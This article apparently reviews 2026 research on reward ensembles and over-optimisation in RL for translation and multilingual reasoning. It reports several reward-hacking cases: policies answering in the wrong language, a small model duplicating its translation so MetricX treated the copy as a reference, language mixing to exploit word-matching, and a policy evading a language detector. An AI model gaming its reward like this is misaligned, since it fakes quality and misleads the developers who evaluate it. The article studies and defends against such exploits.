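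They measured the distortion sentence by sentence for English–Chinese. When they replaced a 7-billion-parameter translation model with a 70-billion-parameter one, COMET and chrF, which counts character sequences shared with a reference, agreed on the direction of change for more than 70% of sentences. When they instead kept the smaller model and used COMET to choose among 20 samples, agreement fell to about 63%, and most of the new disagreements favoured COMET. Even where chrF did not change, COMET rose by almost two points. In an ordinary comparison of systems, people would prefer the system with a lead of that size about 95% of the time.

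Choosing translations with BLEURT, another neural metric, inflated COMET scores in the same way, though less. COMET scores were also too high relative to human scores. The effect was weaker when a metric had only filtered the training data. Filtering with COMET-Kiwi improved every metric, including simple word overlap, so some of that gain was probably real.

Pombal and colleagues propose replacing COMET's inflated score for an optimised system with a prediction based on the scores of many other metrics. They learn to make this prediction from translations by systems that no metric has influenced. On the 2024 test set of the main translation competition, this ranked translations more accurately than leading metrics in most language pairs. The method can't remove a bias that all the metrics share, for the same reason that agreement within an ensemble can't reveal one.

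### Five rewards in TranslateGemma

*TranslateGemma Technical Report* (Google Translate Research Team, 2026) describes released translation models trained with an ensemble of five rewards. The team fine-tuned Gemma 3 on translations, then optimised it against the rewards with reinforcement learning.

| Reward | What it scores |
|---|---|
| MetricX, quality estimation | The translation as a whole |
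| AutoMQM, a fine-tuned 27-billion-parameter Gemma | Errors in particular phrases, weighted by severity |
| chrF | Overlap with a machine-written reference |
| Naturalness judge, a prompted language model | Phrases that a native speaker would not write |
| General reward model | Reasoning, instruction following and multilingual ability |

The training algorithm turns each reward into an advantage, which measures how much better than expected the output was. Rewards for the whole translation give every token the same advantage, while AutoMQM and the naturalness judge give separate advantages to the tokens they mark. The algorithm adds these advantages and rescales the total across the batch. In effect, this is the mean rule with hand-set weights and no penalty for disagreement between rewards. A penalty would make little sense here because the rewards measure different things, and a translation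 can be accurate but still sound foreign.

The five rewards are not fully independent. The references for chrF are translations by Gemini 2.5 Flash, each chosen with MetricX as the best of 128 candidates for its source text. A bias in MetricX can therefore affect the total reward twice, once directly and once through chrF.

Professional translators compared the 27-billion-parameter model with the original Gemma 3 of the same size. Lower error scores are better.

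| Pair | Gemma 3 | TranslateGemma | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Serbian | 10.4 | 8.7 | −1.7 |
| English–Marathi | 4.7 | 3.1 | −1.6 |
| English–Chinese | 7.4 | 6.3 | −1.1 |
| English–Swahili | 5.2 | 4.2 | −1.0 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 6.3 | 5.3 | −1.0 |
| English–Korean | 3.8 | 3.1 | −0.7 |
| English–Italian | 2.5 | 1.8 | −0.7 |
| English–German | 2.2 | 2.3 | +0.1 |
| Czech–German | 10.2 | 10.3 | +0.1 |
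| Japanese–English | 11.6 | 13.4 | +1.8 |

Seven pairs improved, including low-resource pairs such as English–Marathi and English–Swahili. Japanese–English got worse because the model mistranslated more names. The translators saw no improvement in English–German, even though MetricX's error score for that pair fell from 1.63 to 1.19 on a separate test set. The score fell for all 55 pairs in that set. MetricX was one of the rewards, so interference is a likely explanation for the disagreement.

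These results don't show how much the ensemble contributed, because the comparison covers both stages of training at once and the main text includes no version trained against a single reward. The gains in Marathi and Swahili could come entirely from the extra translations in the first stage.

### Faults that training amplified

Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, did run that kind of comparison. To improve translation into languages with few human translations, they trained a model on untranslated text with MetricX as the reward, concentrating on language pairs where the model was still weak.

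MetricX gave good scores to some seriously flawed translations. When asked to translate an English sentence about gymnastics into Chinese, a model could answer in Korean and score −2.36, on a scale from −25 (worst) to 0 (perfect). Paraphrasing the sentence in English scored −3.08. A model with 0.5 billion parameters learned to write its translation twice. This worked because MetricX can also grade against a reference, which is supplied in the same string of text, so MetricX treated the copy as a reference. The model eventually did this every time, although larger models never did.

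Their method, WALAR, adds two terms. A language identifier checks that the output is in the requested language, and any output that fails gets −25. For the rest, the reward is

MetricX score + 20 · F,

where F measures how well the words of the source and the translation match up. If the source has m words, the translation has n, and a multilingual model finds a matched pairs, then F = 2a / (m + n). Take a ten-word source with nine matched pairs. A ten-word translation has F = 0.9 and earns 18 points from this term. Padding it to 15 words lowers F to 0.72 and costs 3.6 points.

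The word-matching term created a new problem by encouraging translations that mix languages, because words copied from the source match perfectly. The language identifier often missed this mixing, so the researchers had to add a second tool that finds foreign passages and masks them before scoring.

The table shows how each term affected LLaMAX, an 8-billion-parameter multilingual model. The last two columns cover translation out of the main test languages. XCOMET here gives outputs in the wrong language the minimum score, and spBLEU counts word pieces shared with a human reference.

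| Reward | Wrong language | Average length in tokens | XCOMET | spBLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 7.7% | 83 | 65.7 | 15.7 |
| MetricX | 92.4% | 40 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| MetricX and language check | 4.0% | 79 | 70.8 | 12.4 |
| Full WALAR reward | 4.4% | 65 | 70.3 | 18.1 |

Training on MetricX alone destroyed the model's ability to translate. Adding the language check fixed the most visible fault. XCOMET then rose well above its starting value, but spBLEU fell below its own, because the model was adding content that wasn't in the source. A developer who watched only XCOMET would have stopped there and preferred that model to the final one. Translations from the model trained on the full reward average 65 tokens, close to the human references' average of 62.

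Gains varied by target language. Averaged over source languages, spBLEU for LLaMAX rose from 13.2 to 17.2 into Swahili and from 12.2 to 18.0 into Turkish, but only from 17.5 to 17.8 into Arabic. Part of the Swahili gain came from the model writing in Swahili more often, up from 83% of the time before training to almost always afterwards. WALAR also improved the 4-billion-parameter TranslateGemma, from 16.0 to 17.0 on average, so Google's five rewards had left room for improvement.

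Human judges preferred WALAR's translations to the original model's in 42% of Azerbaijani–Portuguese cases and 51% of English–Kannada ones. They preferred the original's in about 24% and 10%, respectively, and the rest were ties. The judges did not assess the versions with fewer terms, so the evidence for each term comes from automatic scores. One of these, spBLEU, may overstate the benefit of the word-matching term, since a literal translation tends to do well on both. The weight of 20 was chosen through tests against human reference translations. At 25, average spBLEU fell from 19.7 to 16.7, so a developer without references would have trouble setting the weight.

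### Equal weights in 13 languages

Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026), in *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, tried a simpler combination, using the plain average of COMET-Kiwi and LaBSE as the reward. LaBSE places sentences from many languages in one space and measures how close a translation lies to its source. They included it to catch fluent translations that change the meaning.

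Before training, they tested how well the reward separates good translations from bad. They took six translations of graded quality for each of 50 sentences per language and measured the correlation between reward and quality, where 1 is perfect. They then trained NLLB, a dedicated translation model, to translate from English. The table shows how much the 1.3-billion-parameter version gained on chrF++, a variant of chrF.

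| Language | Discrimination | Gain in chrF++ |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.964 | 0.68 |
| Belarusian | 0.958 | 0.14 |
| Czech | 0.955 | 1.29 |
| Polish | 0.949 | 0.70 |
| Basque | 0.947 | 2.57 |
| Swahili | 0.945 | 2.30 |
| Bengali | 0.943 | 1.13 |
| Turkish | 0.940 | 1.80 |
| Yoruba | 0.929 | 0.12 |
| Simplified Chinese | 0.887 | 1.12 |
| Traditional Chinese | 0.885 | 5.03 |
| Tibetan | 0.872 | 1.33 |
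| Japanese | 0.864 | 0.54 |

The reward sorted translations well in every language, and weighting the metrics equally reduced its performance only slightly. In Yoruba, COMET-Kiwi alone reached 0.81 and LaBSE alone 0.94, and averaging them closed nearly all of that gap. A developer who doesn't know which metric is weak in a given language could reasonably start from equal weights.

But discrimination did not predict the gains. The paper claims that the gains are largest where the reward discriminates best and the model starts out weakest. In the table, however, the rank correlation between discrimination and gain is about −0.16. The published correlation between starting quality and gain is 0.28, and rises to 0.67 without Traditional Chinese, so if anything, languages where the model started out stronger gained more. Traditional Chinese is a special case because NLLB confuses it with Simplified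 Chinese, and much of its gain may come from using the right script.

Arabic has the highest discrimination score of all the languages tested, yet the smaller, 600-million-parameter model gained only 0.10 there, compared with 1.27 from ordinary fine-tuning on human translations. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues attribute this to COMET-Kiwi being poorly calibrated for Arabic word structure, but that is hard to reconcile with its high score on their own test. A more likely reason is that the six test translations differed widely in quality, while training needs the reward to separate translations of similar quality. Ranking accuracy on easy pairs was misleading in English for much the same reason.

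Training failed in a different way for Tibetan. The smaller model gained 3.01 points at its best, but in a longer run its score fell from above 20 to below 2. The training algorithm, GRPO, calculates a translation's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation, here with 0.0001 added. If the standard deviation is 0.1, a translation 0.1 above the mean gets an advantage of 1.0. If the standard deviation is only 0.001, a translation 0.001 above the mean still gets 0.9. Once the translations' rewards were nearly equal, noise therefore affected the policy almost as much as real differences had.

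Because of the same division, a language with narrower gaps between scores doesn't automatically get weaker training under GRPO, as it would under a plain KL-penalised reward. But the division also gives meaningless gaps as much weight as meaningful ones.

In a small human study of the 600-million-parameter model, annotators preferred the trained model's Traditional Chinese in 68% of cases and the original's in 8%. They had no significant preference in Turkish, Bengali or Polish. The researchers did not train a policy on either metric alone, so the benefit of combining them under optimisation is unknown.

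### Gaming a language check

Rewards for using the right language also appear outside translation. Reasoning models often work through a Thai or French mathematics problem in English, and developers may add a reward for staying in the user's language. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching*, found that a policy can get this reward without behaving as developers intended.

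M-Thinker combines a language check on the whole response with a reward, given by a stronger model, for reasoning that matches the English solution. In one published response to a Thai problem, a policy trained with a reproduction of this method mixed Thai with English and Chinese, often within a line. The answer was right, but few people could read the response. The language detector labelled it Thai with a probability above 0.999999.

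A simpler baseline with the same kind of detector mostly did not evade it. The difference seems to come from the second reward, which made reasoning in English and Chinese score higher and so increased the incentive to evade the detector. Adding a reward can therefore expose a previously harmless weakness in another, as the word-matching term did in WALAR.

Wang and colleagues check the language of each line instead. They at first require 10% of lines to be in the target language, and raise this to 95% as training goes on. The next table shows the percentage of responses by 8-billion-parameter models that were both correct and consistent in language, averaged over five languages, under a loose and a strict requirement.

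| Method | 80% of lines | 95% of lines |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-response check | 31.6 | 27.2 |
| M-Thinker | 38.2 | 22.9 |
| Line-by-line check | 37.9 | 34.3 |

M-Thinker ranks first under the loose standard and last under the strict one. The test counts lines, which gives the line-by-line method an advantage. A policy could get round the test by packing English into a few very long lines. The researchers checked for this and found that the longest lines had grown in most languages, but a separate model detected mixed language in fewer than 2% of them.

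### When the answer can be checked

Some damage across languages isn't caused by errors in a reward model. In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) trained nine models on logic and mathematics puzzles whose answers a program can verify, using 11 languages one at a time and then together. Unlike a learned reward model, the program can't misgrade a Swahili answer for lack of Swahili training data.

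Under these rewards, training on English puzzles raised accuracy on new puzzles of the same kinds by 25.9 percentage points in English and by at least 17.3 in every other language. Training on Swahili puzzles raised accuracy in Swahili by 32.2 points, much more than training on English puzzles did.

Some abilities nevertheless declined sharply. On hard mathematics problems, which were not part of the training, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model lost an average of 15.7 points in the language it was trained on and 20.7 in the others. Training on English puzzles avoided most of this loss. The researchers used no KL penalty and ran each setting once, so a more careful training method might avoid more of it.

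If quality in Korean falls during training against a reward model, the reward model is therefore not necessarily at fault. The tasks affected give a clue, because over-optimisation harms the task being rewarded, whereas in Dobler and colleagues' experiments performance fell only on tasks outside the training set. A control run in the same languages with a checkable reward would help show whether the reward model is the cause.

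### From translation to general preferences

The defences probably work less well for general reward models than these translation results suggest, though none of the experiments tests this. A translation metric can compare every output with a source text that determines what the output should mean. A request for advice doesn't determine the answer in this way, so a reward model has less to check a fluent but wrong answer against. Even the translation metrics gave high scores to fluent but wrong translations.

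Translation also makes it easy to find ensemble members that fail in different ways. chrF measures character overlap with a reference translation, so it does not share a neural metric's bias towards fluent prose, and a language identifier catches output in the wrong language, which MetricX barely penalises. General preference ensembles, by contrast, usually combine networks trained on the same comparisons, often from the same backbone. A developer could add checks for language, length or copied text, and these would probably work as well in chat as in translation, but no equally simple check shows whether advice in Korean is sound.

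The failures are more likely to carry over than the gains. MetricX was trained on human ratings in several languages, starting from a model pretrained on 101 languages, yet a policy trained against it still learned to answer in the wrong language. Training a reward model only on English comparisons gives it even less signal that the language of an answer matters.
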